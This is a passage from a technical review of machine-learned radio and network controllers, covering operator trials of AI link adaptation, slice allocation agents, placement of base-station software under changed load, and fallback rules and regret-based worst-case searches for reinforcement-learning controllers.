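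SALAD uses this to catch up when a signal improves. If far fewer recent transmissions failed than predicted, the signal estimate is probably too low, so the base station sometimes tries a rate that is predicted to fail. A separate correction tracks the long-run error rate and makes the choices more cautious when that error rate exceeds the target.

The researchers tested SALAD over the air against an outer-loop rule with the usual downward step of 1 decibel. They used a commercial phone in a chamber that absorbs radio echoes, where a turntable moved an absorbing panel in and out of the signal's path every few seconds. The phone's reports of signal quality proved unreliable in this set-up, so the researchers switched them off for both methods. SALAD gained 14.4 per cent over the rule under heavy traffic and 8.8 per cent under moderate traffic, and was about level under light traffic.

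Those percentages refer to the product of throughput and the spectral efficiency of the chosen rate. The two tend to rise together under heavy traffic. If they rose equally, a combined gain of 14.4 per cent would mean a gain of about 7 per cent in each.

An outer-loop rule with a step of 0.5 decibels matched SALAD under moderate and heavy traffic but missed its error target under light traffic. SALAD's main advantage is therefore that one setting works at all three traffic levels, so an operator need not tune each cell. However, its error rate briefly rose to about 13.5 per cent, above the 10 per cent target, while the signal was improving. This result makes the Xiamen comparison look weaker, because halving or doubling the outer-loop step changed the ranking here, and the Xiamen step was about a hundred times smaller than usual.

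### Trials by mobile operators

Most public results from live networks concern an Ericsson product called AI-native link adaptation or, more recently, the AI-native Scheduler for Link Adaptation. Ericsson tested it with Bell Canada in 2025. AT&T (2026) published results from the United States, as did Ericsson (2026) for the T-Mobile trials. Ericsson (2026) announced the Australian trial with Optus, and SoftBank (2026) published the Japanese results. Jackson's *EE UK boosts 5G mobile broadband network speeds in London via AI* (2026) and GeekRadar's *EE says London's 5G downloads got 26% faster* (2026) give figures for the British operator EE. Le Monde Informatique's *Bouygues Telecom et Ericsson dopent les débits 5G grâce à l'IA* (2026) covers a French test of an Ericsson AI feature.

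| Operator and date of announcement | Setting | Gain in downlink throughput | Gain in spectral efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Canada, April 2025 | Field tests | Up to 20% | Up to 10% |
| AT&T, March 2026 | Proof of concept on an Intel processor | Up to 20% | "Corresponding" |
| Optus, March 2026 | One site | Over 20% in medium to poor radio conditions | No figure |
| T-Mobile, May 2026 | Large trials with live traffic | Up to 15% | Close to 10% |
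| SoftBank, August 2026 | Commercial 5G network | About 10% on average, up to about 50% | About 10% on average, up to about 25% |
| EE, November 2026 | Commercial use across London | 26% on average | Over 13% |
| Bouygues Telecom, December 2026 | Commercial 5G network in the Paris region | 13% on average | No figure |

*Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale* (Tomás, 2026) reported in September 2026 that about 15 Ericsson customers had live deployments or trials of AI in the radio network. Orange Spain was among the operators testing link adaptation, according to Telecompaper's *Ericsson and Orange Spain complete Europe's first live AI RAN trial*, and Bouygues plans to use its feature nationwide in 2027. Such features are harder to deploy across networks with equipment from several makers, a problem SK Telecom raises in *AI-RAN gets real* (Blackman, 2026).

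These trials are evidence for Ericsson's product, but they do not establish how well the training method in its simulator study transfers to a live network. Although the gains are of similar size, none of the announcements identifies the product as the agent that Demirel and colleagues trained. The Optus announcement does name reinforcement learning as the core technology. However, according to SoftBank, Ericsson trained the model on actual network data and tuned it to predict channel capacity, whereas the published agent learned in a simulator and estimated the value of each rate.

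Operators have also tried learned control of settings that change more slowly, such as antenna coverage. Verizon reports up to 8.9 per cent more downlink throughput from an rApp that reshapes coverage. SoftBank (2026) reports that an AI system that adjusts coverage as crowds move raised downlink throughput by about 24 per cent in a demonstration at Expo 2025 in Osaka.

Converge Digest's *Ericsson and KDDI complete AI driven uplink optimization trial* describes a trial by the Japanese operator KDDI across about 1,500 5G cells and 1,300 4G cells. An Ericsson rApp targeted uplink interference in the busiest cells, and average uplink throughput rose by 3.1 per cent in 5G and 9.6 per cent in 4G. The 5G figure is much smaller than those in the table, but it concerns a different task, so it doesn't imply that link adaptation would bring equally small gains across as many cells.

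### Why throughput can rise faster than capacity

EE's download speeds rose by twice as much as its spectral efficiency, which looks odd for one change to one network. A simple model from queueing theory offers an explanation. If a cell can carry C units per second, users request L units per second, and active users share the cell equally, the typical speed of a download is

C − L

Suppose C is 100 and L is 50, so downloads run at 50. If better link adaptation raises C by 13 per cent, to 113, downloads run at 63, which is 26 per cent faster. Each download finishes sooner, which frees capacity for the others.

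The exact match with EE's figures is probably a coincidence, since real cells have many different loads. But the model shows why throughput gains from different operators are hard to compare. With L at 20 instead of 50, the same improvement would speed up downloads by only 16 per cent. Spectral efficiency is the better column to compare because it depends less on how busy the cells were. Its figures are also closer together, at roughly 10 to 13 per cent where operators give an average or typical value.

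### What "up to" and average figures leave out

"Up to 20 per cent" describes the best result in a test. SoftBank's best throughput gain was about five times its average. The announcements from Bell Canada, AT&T and T-Mobile use "up to" for throughput, so their typical gains could be far lower. The Optus figure covers only medium to poor radio conditions at a single site.

An average is more informative, but it can be positive even when some locations do worse. If SoftBank had tested ten locations, for example, an average gain of 10 per cent could mean that one location gained 50 per cent, five gained 14 per cent and four lost 5 per cent. SoftBank does not publish the number of locations or the spread of results, so readers cannot rule this out.

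Averages over users can hide more, because fast connections dominate them. If one phone goes from 100 to 115 Mbps and another drops from 2 to 1, the average speed rises by almost 14 per cent while the second user's speed halves. GeekRadar makes a related point about London, where EE gave no separate figure for the slowest connections. A change in speed matters most to users on those connections, because a video that already plays smoothly gains little from another 15 Mbps.

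Rare failures barely change an average. If a cell gains 13 per cent in 999 hours and carries no traffic in the thousandth, its average gain is still 12.9 per cent. A trial of a few weeks may also miss the conditions most likely to cause trouble, such as a stadium event, a new model of phone or a faulty neighbouring cell.

One badly chosen rate does little harm because the phone requests the block again, but a model that is wrong for a whole class of channels does more harm, as LOLLA's line-of-sight test showed. The T-Mobile, Optus, AT&T and SoftBank announcements do not describe a fallback for this case or report any location where the old rule did better. SoftBank lists robustness and stability among the qualities it evaluated, but gives results only for throughput and spectral efficiency.

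Operators could answer most of these questions with data they already collect. They could publish the share of cells that got worse, the change in speed for the slowest 5 per cent of users and the block error rate before and after. They could also switch each cell between the old and new software at random times, so that changes in traffic or weather would not affect the comparison.

### The Puffer trial

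*Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised test of this kind on video streaming, where a controller repeatedly chooses the picture quality that a connection can support. The Stanford University researchers built a public streaming site called Puffer and randomly assigned viewers' sessions to different controllers. Over about a year, more than 63,000 users watched 38.6 years of video. Learned and other sophisticated controllers that had done well in simulation struggled to beat a simple rule based on how much video the viewer's device had already stored. A new controller that did beat it used learning only to predict how long each piece of video would take to send, and was trained on data from the live site. The trial also showed that it took about two years of accumulated viewing to reliably tell apart two controllers that differed by 15 per cent. Later work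 on the same site had more success with simulation. Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plume*, changed how often each recorded connection appeared in training, and their learned controller improved picture quality and cut stalls by as much as 75 per cent in live use.

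## Dividing capacity among services in Open RAN, and tests under changed conditions

Link adaptation deals with one transmission at a time, whereas a slice controller, which can run as an xApp, divides a limited number of resource blocks among services, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. There is little evidence on how learned slice controllers cope with changed conditions, and the most direct test comes from a related task, placing base-station software on computers.

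### What MORPH controls

In *MORPH*, Ebrahimi Dorcheh, Seyfi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent at Clemson University to divide the 106 resource blocks of one 5G cell among three slices.

| Slice | Users | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Low-latency service | 3 | Deliver packets of 1.5–4 megabits within 400 ms |
| Mobile broadband | 3 | At least 5 Mbps each |
| Connected devices | 8 | 3.5 Mbps each for at least 95% of them |

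The state records each user's slice, current demand and received signal strength, which makes 42 numbers for 14 users. An action divides the 106 blocks among the slices, for example into 40, 45 and 21, and there are 5,778 possible divisions. The base station's proportional-fair scheduler then works within those limits.

The latency target is lenient for a service of this kind, but the packets are large. Delivering 4 megabits in 400 ms requires 10 Mbps, so latency depends mainly on how many blocks the slice gets.

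The reward has to put three different services on one scale. Ebrahimi Dorcheh, Seyfi and Afghah (2025), in *DORA*, give a full formula for an earlier agent, which served two low-latency users, two broadband users and ten devices. Its total reward is 0.5 × latency score + 0.4 × broadband score + 0.1 × device score, where

- latency score = (400 − average latency in ms) / 400
- broadband score = (average throughput in Mbps − 7) / 7
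- device score = share of devices served − 1.

The first two scores cannot rise above 0 or fall below −1, so the agent gains nothing by exceeding a target and can spend the spare blocks elsewhere. (The published formula has the signs of these two scores reversed. It would penalise service that beats the target and ignore service that misses it, though the results suggest that the software used the intended version.)

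The weights determine how much a gain in one service counts against a loss in another. Connecting one more device adds 0.01 to the reward, as much as cutting an excessive average latency by 8 ms or raising an inadequate average throughput by 0.175 Mbps. Because the reward uses averages, it can miss poor service to individual users. If one low-latency user waits 200 ms and another waits 600 ms, the average is exactly 400 ms, and the agent receives no penalty even though the second user's packets are always late.

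MORPH changes the weights to suit the setting. Low-latency traffic has a weight of 0.4 in a smart factory, and connected devices have the same weight in a smart city. In a stadium, the weights favour broadband.

### Two estimates of throughput

To learn which split is best, the agent needs to know how much data a given number of blocks will carry. MORPH combines two sources. One is OpenAirInterface, an open-source version of the complete 5G software, which includes retransmissions, control messages and processing delays. It runs too slowly to test every split at every signal strength, so Ebrahimi Dorcheh and colleagues measured throughput with all 106 blocks and scaled it down in proportion. The other source is a fast simulator of the radio signal alone, which can try any combination but leaves out the rest of the software. Training uses

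0.5 × measured estimate + 0.5 × simulated estimate

Suppose that, at some signal strength, the full 106 blocks carry 60 Mbps according to the measurements and 80 Mbps according to the simulator, so the blend is 70 Mbps. To give a user 7 Mbps, an agent would assign 13 blocks based on the measurements, 10 based on the simulator and 11 based on the blend. If the measurements are right, those 11 blocks deliver only 6.2 Mbps.

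It is therefore unclear why blending should help in a test that runs on OpenAirInterface itself. The MORPH paper attributes the benefit to the simulator encouraging exploration while the measurements discourage splits that the full software cannot achieve. The blend might also offset errors from the proportional scaling. The published results cover only equal weights, so they don't show whether another blend, such as 80 per cent measurement, would have done better.

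MORPH narrows the gap between a simple simulator and complete 5G software, but not the gap between that software and real radio conditions. OpenAirInterface ran in a mode that simulates the radio channel, with plain background noise and no echoes. Running several phones at once overloaded the computer and distorted the measurements, so the test activated them one at a time. It therefore did not include interference or competition between phones, two of the main difficulties in a busy cell.

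### Results against learned agents and hand-written rules

The two baselines were agents trained on only one of the sources. In each setting, MORPH did best on the service with the greatest weight. It had the lowest latency in the factory, the highest broadband throughput in the stadium and the most connected devices in the smart city. These gains came with lower broadband throughput in the factory and the city, and fewer connected devices in the stadium.

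Ebrahimi Dorcheh and colleagues chart these results for each service, without giving percentages or the weighted total that the agents were trained to maximise. Either a better policy or one that only gives the main service higher priority would produce this pattern. The weighted totals would help to distinguish between them.

The comparison also has no hand-written rules, whereas the earlier DORA test had three. The first always gave the three slices 40, 40 and 20 per cent of the blocks, the second served the slices in order of priority, and the third shared blocks equally among active users. The DORA test also included a second learned agent, a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action.

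| Service | Best methods | DORA's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low latency | Fixed split | Slightly behind at 400 ms, level at about 440 ms |
| Broadband | Fixed split and equal sharing did well | Close to the DQN, which was slightly ahead |
| Connected devices | Priority rule and DQN | About level with equal sharing |

According to the abstract, DORA's agent outperforms all these methods, but in the detailed results no policy did best on all three services, and the agent's advantage was that it balanced performance across them. The fixed split left 22 blocks for connected devices, enough for four of the ten at five blocks each. But an engineer could have moved some blocks to that slice, and a fixed split tuned to this traffic would have been a harder test.

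In *FAROS* (Eftekhari, Mortazavi and colleagues, 2026), a short list of if-then rules outperformed a learned controller. The learned system has an agent for each of three groups of users. At each step, an agent can raise or lower its group's resources by 10 per cent, switch the scheduler, do both or do nothing. It receives a forecast of service quality, and a set of hand-written checks can replace its choice. When service was at risk at the start, the system recovered within ten steps in 90.6 per cent of cases. The if-then rules, using the same forecast and thresholds, recovered in 97.6 per cent, and Eftekhari and colleagues therefore do not claim that their system is better.

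The three groups in this test did not share a pool of resource blocks, so the rule could add capacity for one group without taking it from another. Its lead might shrink in a real cell, but the result still shows why comparing learned agents only with each other cannot establish that a network needs one.

### Evolving a population of policies

MORPH tries to make one policy sturdier by improving the information it learns from. Kouchaki, Abdalla and Marojevic (2025), in *Federated Neuroevolution O-RAN*, leave the environment alone and vary the policy. Their agents steer traffic and allocate resources, while a separate xApp helps any agent that stops improving:

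1. The agent monitors its reward and, if this falls short, sends the weights of its neural network to the second xApp.
2. The second xApp creates a population of 40 to 125 networks with different weights and scores them.
3. It keeps the best few, averages the weights of pairs to make new networks, and adds random changes.
4. After many such generations, it sends improved weights back to the agent.

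The method can help an agent stuck on a mediocre policy that no small adjustment improves. In a test with two cooperating agents, one stalled at a reward of 800 without evolution, but both reached the target of 1,000 with it. Single agents also learned faster and more steadily with evolution. The second xApp took up to one second per step, but it ran on its own computing resources, so the agents kept making decisions while it ran.

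The baseline was the same agent without evolution, and it used far less computing power. The largest single-agent experiment evolved 125 networks over 300 generations, which gives 37,500 candidates. Restarting ordinary training several times and keeping the best result would have been a more equal comparison. Kouchaki and colleagues do not explain how the second xApp scores so many candidates without letting them control the network, which an operator would need to know before trying the method.

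"Robustness" in this study means reliable learning. The seven experiments used software that passed messages in place of radio signals, and none tested an agent under conditions different from those it was trained in. Selecting the best of 125 policies in one environment may produce a policy that suits only that environment. Barker and colleagues, who include MORPH's main authors, similarly argue in their review that methods which evolve populations generalise only if training exposes the policies to meaningfully different conditions.

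Tests described as generalisation can also stay close to the training conditions. *Temporally Encoded Double DQN for Proactive PRB Allocation* (2026) trained a slice controller with 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 active devices and tested it with 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Every test value lies within the training range, so the results do not show how the controller would perform with 20 devices.

### Placing base-station software under changed conditions

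*Feasibility-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Habibi, Costa-Pérez and Schotten, 2026) tests agents well beyond the range of conditions used in training. In Open RAN, the central and distributed units of a base station are software that can run in a data centre. The agents place 16 of these software components on 8 virtual machines, each with limited storage and computing power. An agent handles the components in a fixed order and chooses among the machines with enough room. It receives a reward of 1/16 for each component it places and a penalty of 1 whenever no machine has room. If it places all 16, it also receives a small bonus for using the machines efficiently.

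One agent is a DQN. The other, a Double DQN, uses separate networks to choose the next action and to estimate its value, which reduces the tendency to overestimate. Habibi and colleagues compared them with five simple methods:

- **Random** picks any machine with room.
- **First-fit** picks the first machine with room.
- **Best-fit** picks the machine that will have the least space left.
- **First-fit decreasing** sorts the requests from largest to smallest, then applies first-fit.
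- **Wastage-aware** looks for little leftover space, a balance between leftover storage and computing power, and a machine already in use.

An exact optimiser considered the whole list at once, with a limit of 30 seconds.

The agents trained at a load of 75 per cent, meaning that total demand was about three-quarters of total capacity. Habibi and colleagues then changed the conditions without retraining the agents. The table gives the percentage of requests placed, averaged over ten test cases.

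| Condition | DQN | Double DQN | Random | First-fit | Best-fit | First-fit decreasing | Wastage-aware | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions, 75% load | 99.4 | 100 | 95.6 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 99.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Ample capacity, 50% load | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Scarce capacity, 95% load | 79.4 | 76.9 | 78.1 | 78.7 | 78.1 | 76.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 |
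| All demands 25% heavier | 80.6 | 81.2 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 80.0 | 79.4 | 86.3 | 94.4 |
| All machines 20% smaller | 80.6 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 80.0 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 85.0 | 94.4 |
| Demand above capacity, 120% load | 58.8 | 60.6 | 59.4 | 61.9 | 60.6 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 73.8 |
| Fragmentation | 94.4 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 100 | 93.8 | 100 |
| Central unit needs 50% more computing | 95.0 | 93.8 | 91.9 | 92.5 | 91.2 | 94.4 | 96.3 | 100 |
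| Distributed unit needs 50% more storage | 83.1 | 83.8 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 85.0 | 84.4 | 95.6 |
| High storage paired with high computing | 94.4 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 93.8 | 97.5 | 100 | 95.6 | 100 |
| High storage paired with low computing | 93.8 | 94.4 | 93.8 | 91.2 | 93.1 | 98.8 | 100 | 100 |
| 32 requests on 16 machines | 98.4 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 98.1 | 98.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Fragmentation means that there is enough free space in total, but it is split into pieces too small to use. For example, suppose two machines have 10 units each and requests of 4, 4, 6 and 6 arrive in that order. First-fit puts both 4s on the first machine and a 6 on the second, which leaves gaps of 2 and 4 and no room for the last 6. Sorting the requests largest first puts a 6 and a 4 on each machine, so everything fits. Sorting helps less when capacity is scarce, because the large requests then use up space that could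 have held several small ones.

The tests with scarce capacity, heavier demands and smaller machines are nearly equivalent. Each brings the load to about 94 or 95 per cent, and the results are almost identical. The amount of spare capacity matters most, as Habibi and colleagues also conclude.

Across those three conditions and the 120 per cent load, where space was tightest, each agent placed 479 of 640 requests, the random method placed 478 and the wastage-aware rule placed 510. What the agents had learned at 75 per cent load therefore gave them almost no advantage over random placement when space was short, a result the paper does not highlight.

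### Training and testing on the same list

Habibi and colleagues trained a new agent for each test case, then ran the in-distribution test on the same list of requests and machines. The scores of 99.4 and 100 per cent under training conditions therefore measure how well an agent can solve one fixed problem over hundreds of attempts, not how well it would handle a new list of the same kind, which is what an operator would face.

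The closest thing to such a test is the larger problem, which has new requests but the same 75 per cent load. The networks can handle a different number of machines because they score each one separately from 15 features. Of 320 requests, the DQN failed to place 5, the Double DQN 4, first-fit 6 and random placement 14. First-fit decreasing, the wastage-aware rule and the optimiser placed them all. The agents therefore learned something that carries over to new lists of requests, but they did only about as well as first-fit, which needs no training.

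Training a new agent for each list also makes little sense. At the ordinary size, training typically took 43 to 49 seconds, while the optimiser found a provably optimal placement in about 2 seconds. Once trained, an agent takes 0.35 milliseconds per request, but the wastage-aware rule takes 0.05 milliseconds.

Model size made little difference. *SliceMapper* (Habibi, Costa-Pérez and Schotten, 2026), a companion study from March, used the same task with simpler learners. Its linear agents, which have only 15 adjustable numbers, placed 99.0 to 99.2 per cent of requests on their own training lists. The neural networks, with 18,689, placed 99.0 and 99.6 per cent in the same benchmark. Other agents in *SliceMapper* stored a separate value for every situation they met, in tables built for a fixed number of machines, so they could not be applied to the larger problem.

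### Separating impossible demand from poor decisions

At 120 per cent load, total demand exceeds total capacity, so no method can place every request. *SliceMapper* attributes the low scores at this load to that shortage rather than to a failure of learning, but the shortage explains only part of the DQN's result. The optimiser placed 73.8 per cent of the same requests, while the DQN placed 58.8 per cent.

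The optimiser provides a reference for what was possible. An agent's distance from the best achievable result is its regret, and here part of that distance has an innocent explanation. The optimiser sees the whole list and can turn away a large request to make room for two small ones. The agents must take requests in order and may not refuse one that fits. The wastage-aware rule works under the same restriction, so it makes a useful second reference. Converting the percentages to counts divides the DQN's losses into three parts, each out of 160 requests:

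| Condition | Not placed even by the optimiser | Also lost by the wastage-aware rule | Also lost by the DQN | DQN's total losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce capacity | 9 | 13 | 11 | 33 |
| Heavier demands | 9 | 13 | 9 | 31 |
| Smaller machines | 9 | 15 | 7 | 31 |
| Demand above capacity | 42 | 20 | 4 | 66 |

The agent scored by far the lowest in the last condition, but this is the weakest evidence of poor decisions. The DQN had the least choice there, most of its losses were probably unavoidable, and it did only slightly worse than the simple rule. When capacity was scarce, the rule could have saved a third of the lost requests under the same restrictions. An operator who saw only the agent's scores would still blame it most for the last condition.

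The middle column combines losses from deciding in order with losses from the rule's own mistakes, so some of them may also have been avoidable. The table also cannot show how much of the DQN's shortfall came from unfamiliar conditions. To measure this, Habibi and colleagues would have had to train another agent at 95 per cent load and compare it with the first.

When the optimiser stops at the time limit with some requests unplaced, a complete placement may still be possible, so the first column may overstate the impossible share. In the main benchmark, the optimiser proved its answer optimal for all 30 lists of 16 requests, but for only one of the 30 lists of 32 and none of the lists of 64.

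## Finding a learned controller's worst cases and guarding against them

Unlike the optimiser in the placement tests, a controller on a live network has no access to future requests, and no test can cover every condition it might meet. An operator can still monitor a learned controller while it runs and switch to a simpler method when it seems unreliable. The operator can also search for its failures before deployment and add rules to prevent them. Most of the detailed evidence on both approaches comes from video streaming and Internet congestion control, not from radio scheduling.

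### Handing over to a fallback

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that a learned network controller should detect unfamiliar situations as it runs and switch to a fallback. They tested the idea on Pensieve, a reinforcement-learning agent that sets the picture quality of streamed video by picking one of six bitrates for each chunk of about four seconds. The fallback was Buffer-Based, a simple rule that picks the bitrate according to how much video the player has stored, like the one that did well in the Puffer trial.

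They compared three signals of unfamiliarity:

- Unusual inputs. A statistical model learns the region that contains most of the training data, then checks whether the mean and spread of recent download speeds fall inside it.
- Disagreement about actions. Five agents train on the same data from different random starting points. If they favour different bitrates, the situation is probably unfamiliar.
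- Disagreement about value. Five neural networks estimate the future reward of a single Pensieve agent, and the signal is how far their estimates differ.

The system does not switch controllers because of a single unusual reading. With the first signal, it hands over control after three unusual readings in a row, or about 12 seconds of video. With the other two, it drops the two networks furthest from the average and measures the disagreement among the remaining three. It hands over control when the variance of that measure over the last five decisions stays above a threshold for a set number of decisions. Rotman and colleagues do not describe a rule for returning control to Pensieve.

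As with drift alarms, a more sensitive threshold detects problems sooner but causes more false alarms. To compare the signals fairly, Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three versions gave the same video quality under training conditions.

The data came from a 3G network in Norway, a 4G network in Belgium and four artificial sources. When training and test data came from the same source, Pensieve beat Buffer-Based in all six cases. The three protected versions performed between the two, so they lost some of Pensieve's advantage by handing control to Buffer-Based unnecessarily.

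In the 30 combinations where the sources differed, Pensieve usually did worse than Buffer-Based and sometimes worse than picking bitrates at random. All three signals improved Pensieve's worst, average and median results. Disagreement about actions helped least, leaving the average below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five agents learned different but equally good policies. The agents would then disagree even in familiar conditions, so the threshold would have to be higher and real problems would be missed. Checking the inputs gave the best average and the best worst case, while disagreement about value gave the highest single result.

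An input check took about 0.5 milliseconds per decision, and the other two took 3 to 4. These delays hardly matter for a choice made every few seconds, but they are too long for a base-station scheduler with half-millisecond slots.

Unfamiliarity is also only an indirect sign of trouble, because a controller may cope well with new conditions or fail in familiar ones. The slice scheduler in *Agentic Quantum Deep Reinforcement Learning for RAN Slicing* (2026) uses a more direct trigger, the waiting time of urgent packets. When that time gets close to the limit, a fixed rule serves the packet with the earliest deadline first, and the proportional-fair rule takes over for broadband users. This happens whether the delay was caused by a crowd, a fault or a bad policy.

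Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, describes it as the dominant proposal for allowing learned policies in radio control. It is appealing because engineers don't have to verify the neural network, only the fallback and the switching condition, which are both small and deterministic. But the fallback has to start from whatever state the learned policy leaves behind. If the switch comes late, the queue may already contain more urgent packets than any rule can deliver on time.

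### Low reward and high regret

To protect a controller against particular failures, engineers first have to find them. An obvious method is to search for network conditions in which the controller earns a low reward. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, explain why this tends to find the wrong cases. Their system, REGUARD, searches for high regret instead:

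R(e) = J(best reference; e) − J(controller; e)

Here e is a scenario, meaning a sequence of network conditions such as the bandwidth at each step, and J is the total reward expected in that scenario. The best reference is whichever of a set of alternative methods does best in it. An invented example shows the difference:

| Scenario | Controller's reward | Best reference's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
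| Ordinary traffic | 88 | 90 | 2 |
| Link almost dead | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fast link with occasional packet loss | 6 | 95 | 89 |

A search for low reward returns the dead link, where no method could have done much better. The controller wasted nearly all of the fast link's available capacity, and a search for high regret finds that case.

The last row resembles a real result from Sage, a learned congestion controller that decides how fast a computer sends data across the Internet. On a fast link with intermittent losses, Sage cut its sending rate so sharply that its throughput was 94 per cent below that of BBR, a standard hand-written method.

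### The two-level search

REGUARD's outer search is a reinforcement-learning agent that chooses the network conditions one step at a time. Its reward is the regret of the controller under test. The inner search finds the best reference for the same conditions.

| Controller | Task | What the outer search can vary | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Choose video bitrates | Bandwidth | Best bitrate sequence for the next few chunks |
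| Sage | Set a sender's speed | Bandwidth, loss and delay | Best of BBR, Cubic and NewReno |
| Park | Assign jobs to ten servers | Job sizes and arrival times | Best of three simple rules |

A portfolio of hand-written methods works as a reference because each method suits different conditions, but comparing them is meaningful only if they all run under the same network conditions. For Sage, Hè and colleagues run the four methods on separate emulated links and change all the links at the same moment. Each method has its own queue, so one method's mistakes cannot slow down another.

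They also prove that the true worst-case regret exceeds the regret REGUARD finds by at most the sum of two errors. The first is the outer search's error, which is how far the regret in its scenario falls short of the highest it could have found with the same reference. The second is the reference's error, which is how far it falls short of the ideal reference in the true worst case. If REGUARD finds a regret of 60 and the errors are at most 5 and 10, the true worst-case regret is at most 75.

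The paper gives no values for the two errors, so the bound cannot be calculated for any of the three controllers. Operators do get a set of reproducible failures, each of which shows that the worst case is at least that bad.

Pensieve also has a different kind of reference, which tries every sequence of bitrates over a short window and already knows the bandwidth that each chunk will get. No real controller can know future bandwidth, which accounts for part of Pensieve's regret.

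### The size of the gaps

According to the abstract, the controllers lose 43 to 64 per cent of achievable performance in the scenarios REGUARD finds. In the detailed results, this range covers only Park and Sage, because Pensieve's gap is measured on a logarithmic scale (apparently base 10).

| Controller and measure | Normal conditions | Best rival search | REGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve, logarithm of the gap in video quality | 1.09 | 4.00 (random) | 4.84 |
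| Sage, performance lost | 1.7% | 40.7% (random) | 63.8% |
| Park, gap in job completion time | 0.3% | 7.1% (Gilad and colleagues' method) | 43.5% |

Park's gap reached 203.8 per cent in the worst case. This figure presumably measures extra completion time, because a loss of achievable performance could not exceed 100 per cent. On average, jobs took about 43 per cent longer than under the best simple rule.

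The paper reports REGUARD's advantage over earlier searches as 57 per cent to 6 times in the abstract, up to 7 times in the introduction, 1.6 to 7.0 times in the results and up to 6 times in the conclusion. These figures all follow from the table. For Sage, the gap REGUARD found is 1.57 times the best rival search's, or 57 per cent larger, and for Park it is 6.2 times. For Pensieve, the ratio is 7.0 after undoing the logarithm, and the abstract and conclusion seem to leave it out.

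The 7-fold figure compares REGUARD with random sampling, although the introduction presents it as a comparison with three purpose-built search methods. Random sampling was also the strongest competing method for Sage. The purpose-built methods barely raised Pensieve's gap above normal, to between 1.19 and 1.29, so a ratio against them would be in the thousands. An operator who cannot run REGUARD's search could therefore learn a lot from random tests, as long as each test includes a reference method.

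### From failures to rules

Each failure comes with a record of what a better method did under the same conditions. Hè and colleagues turn these records into rules:

1. They replay the scenarios with high regret and label the controller's decisions as too aggressive, too cautious or acceptable.
2. They describe the state at each decision relative to normal traffic, for example "buffer in the lowest 10 per cent of normal values".
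3. A rule-learning program finds combinations of such conditions that go with a label.
4. During use, the system checks the current state against the rules. If none applies, the controller's action stands.

One rule limits Pensieve to 750 kilobits per second when the amount of stored video and a recent download speed are both in their lowest 10 per cent, a recent download delay is in its highest 5 per cent, and the next chunk is unusually large even at a medium bitrate.

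The rule limits which bitrates are allowed, and the system uses whichever of those Pensieve scores highest. Suppose Pensieve scores 1,200 kbps at 0.40, 300 kbps at 0.25 and 750 kbps at 0.20. Without the rule, the system would use 1,200 kbps. The rule allows only 300 and 750 kbps, so the system uses 300 kbps, which has the higher score. Other rules can set a lower limit, so that together the rules define a safe range.

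Sage's actions are continuous, so its rules raise or lower the sending rate by a fixed step. A test in which bandwidth fell from 150 to 5 Mbps and later recovered shows why Sage needs the upward steps. After the longest slow period, BBR took 0.95 seconds to get more than 1,000 packets in transit again, while Sage took 1.85 seconds to get more than 100.

For Park, the rules restrict which servers it may use. In the workloads REGUARD found, Park sent 76 per cent of jobs to one slow server, although at least one fast server was idle at 98 per cent of decisions. Under normal workloads, that slow server received less than 6 per cent of jobs. An engineer can read the rule that corrects this and see what was wrong, which is much harder with a retrained neural network.

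The first set of rules cut the gap by 85 per cent for Pensieve, 80 per cent for Sage and 79 per cent for Park, on test scenarios that were not used to derive the rules. Pensieve's rules use only its present state, so closing most of its gap evidently did not require knowledge of the future.

A harder test is to search again for failures of the protected controller. Hè and colleagues did this repeatedly, each time adding the new failures to the data and learning a new set of rules.

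| Average gap found by a new search | No rules | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve (logarithm) | 4.84 | 1.93 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.09 |
| Sage | 63.8% | 15.3% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Park | 33.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 0.3% |

The paper reports a final reduction of 74 per cent for Pensieve, but this measures the change in the logarithm of the gap. The gap itself shrank about 4,000-fold. The paper does not explain why Park starts at 33.5 per cent here and at 43.5 per cent in the earlier comparison.

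The rules helped less with some failures that other methods had found. On scenarios from Indago, one of the purpose-built searches, they removed 22 per cent of Pensieve's gap and 36 per cent of Park's. These gaps were already small, but the result suggests that the rules work better on the kinds of failure REGUARD looks for than on other kinds.

### Why retraining on failures did harm

The usual alternative is to train the neural network further on the scenarios where it failed. When Hè and colleagues did this, the gap under normal conditions grew by up to 24 per cent for Pensieve and 81 per cent for Park, and about 15-fold for Sage. The rules reduced the same gap by 19 to 36 per cent.

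Because a neural network uses the same weights for every input, training Sage to send faster after a loss on one kind of link also affects how it behaves on links where caution was right. A rule, by contrast, changes the action only in the states it describes.

The harm was serious only for Sage, whose gap on normal traffic would rise from 1.7 to roughly 25 per cent. Park's gap would rise by 81 per cent, but only from 0.29 to about 0.5 per cent, which few operators would notice. The comparison may also understate the value of retraining, because the fine-tuning data came from five collections of generated scenarios and the paper does not list normal traffic among them. Keeping some old examples, as LEAF did for traffic forecasts, might have protected Sage's normal performance.

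### What the search can miss

The operator has to define which conditions are feasible, and this choice can determine the result. In the most extreme case reported for Pensieve, it selected 4,300 kbps when the link carried 1 kbps, so a four-second chunk would take almost five hours to arrive. The reference selected 300 kbps, at which the chunk would take 20 minutes, also too long to be useful to a viewer.

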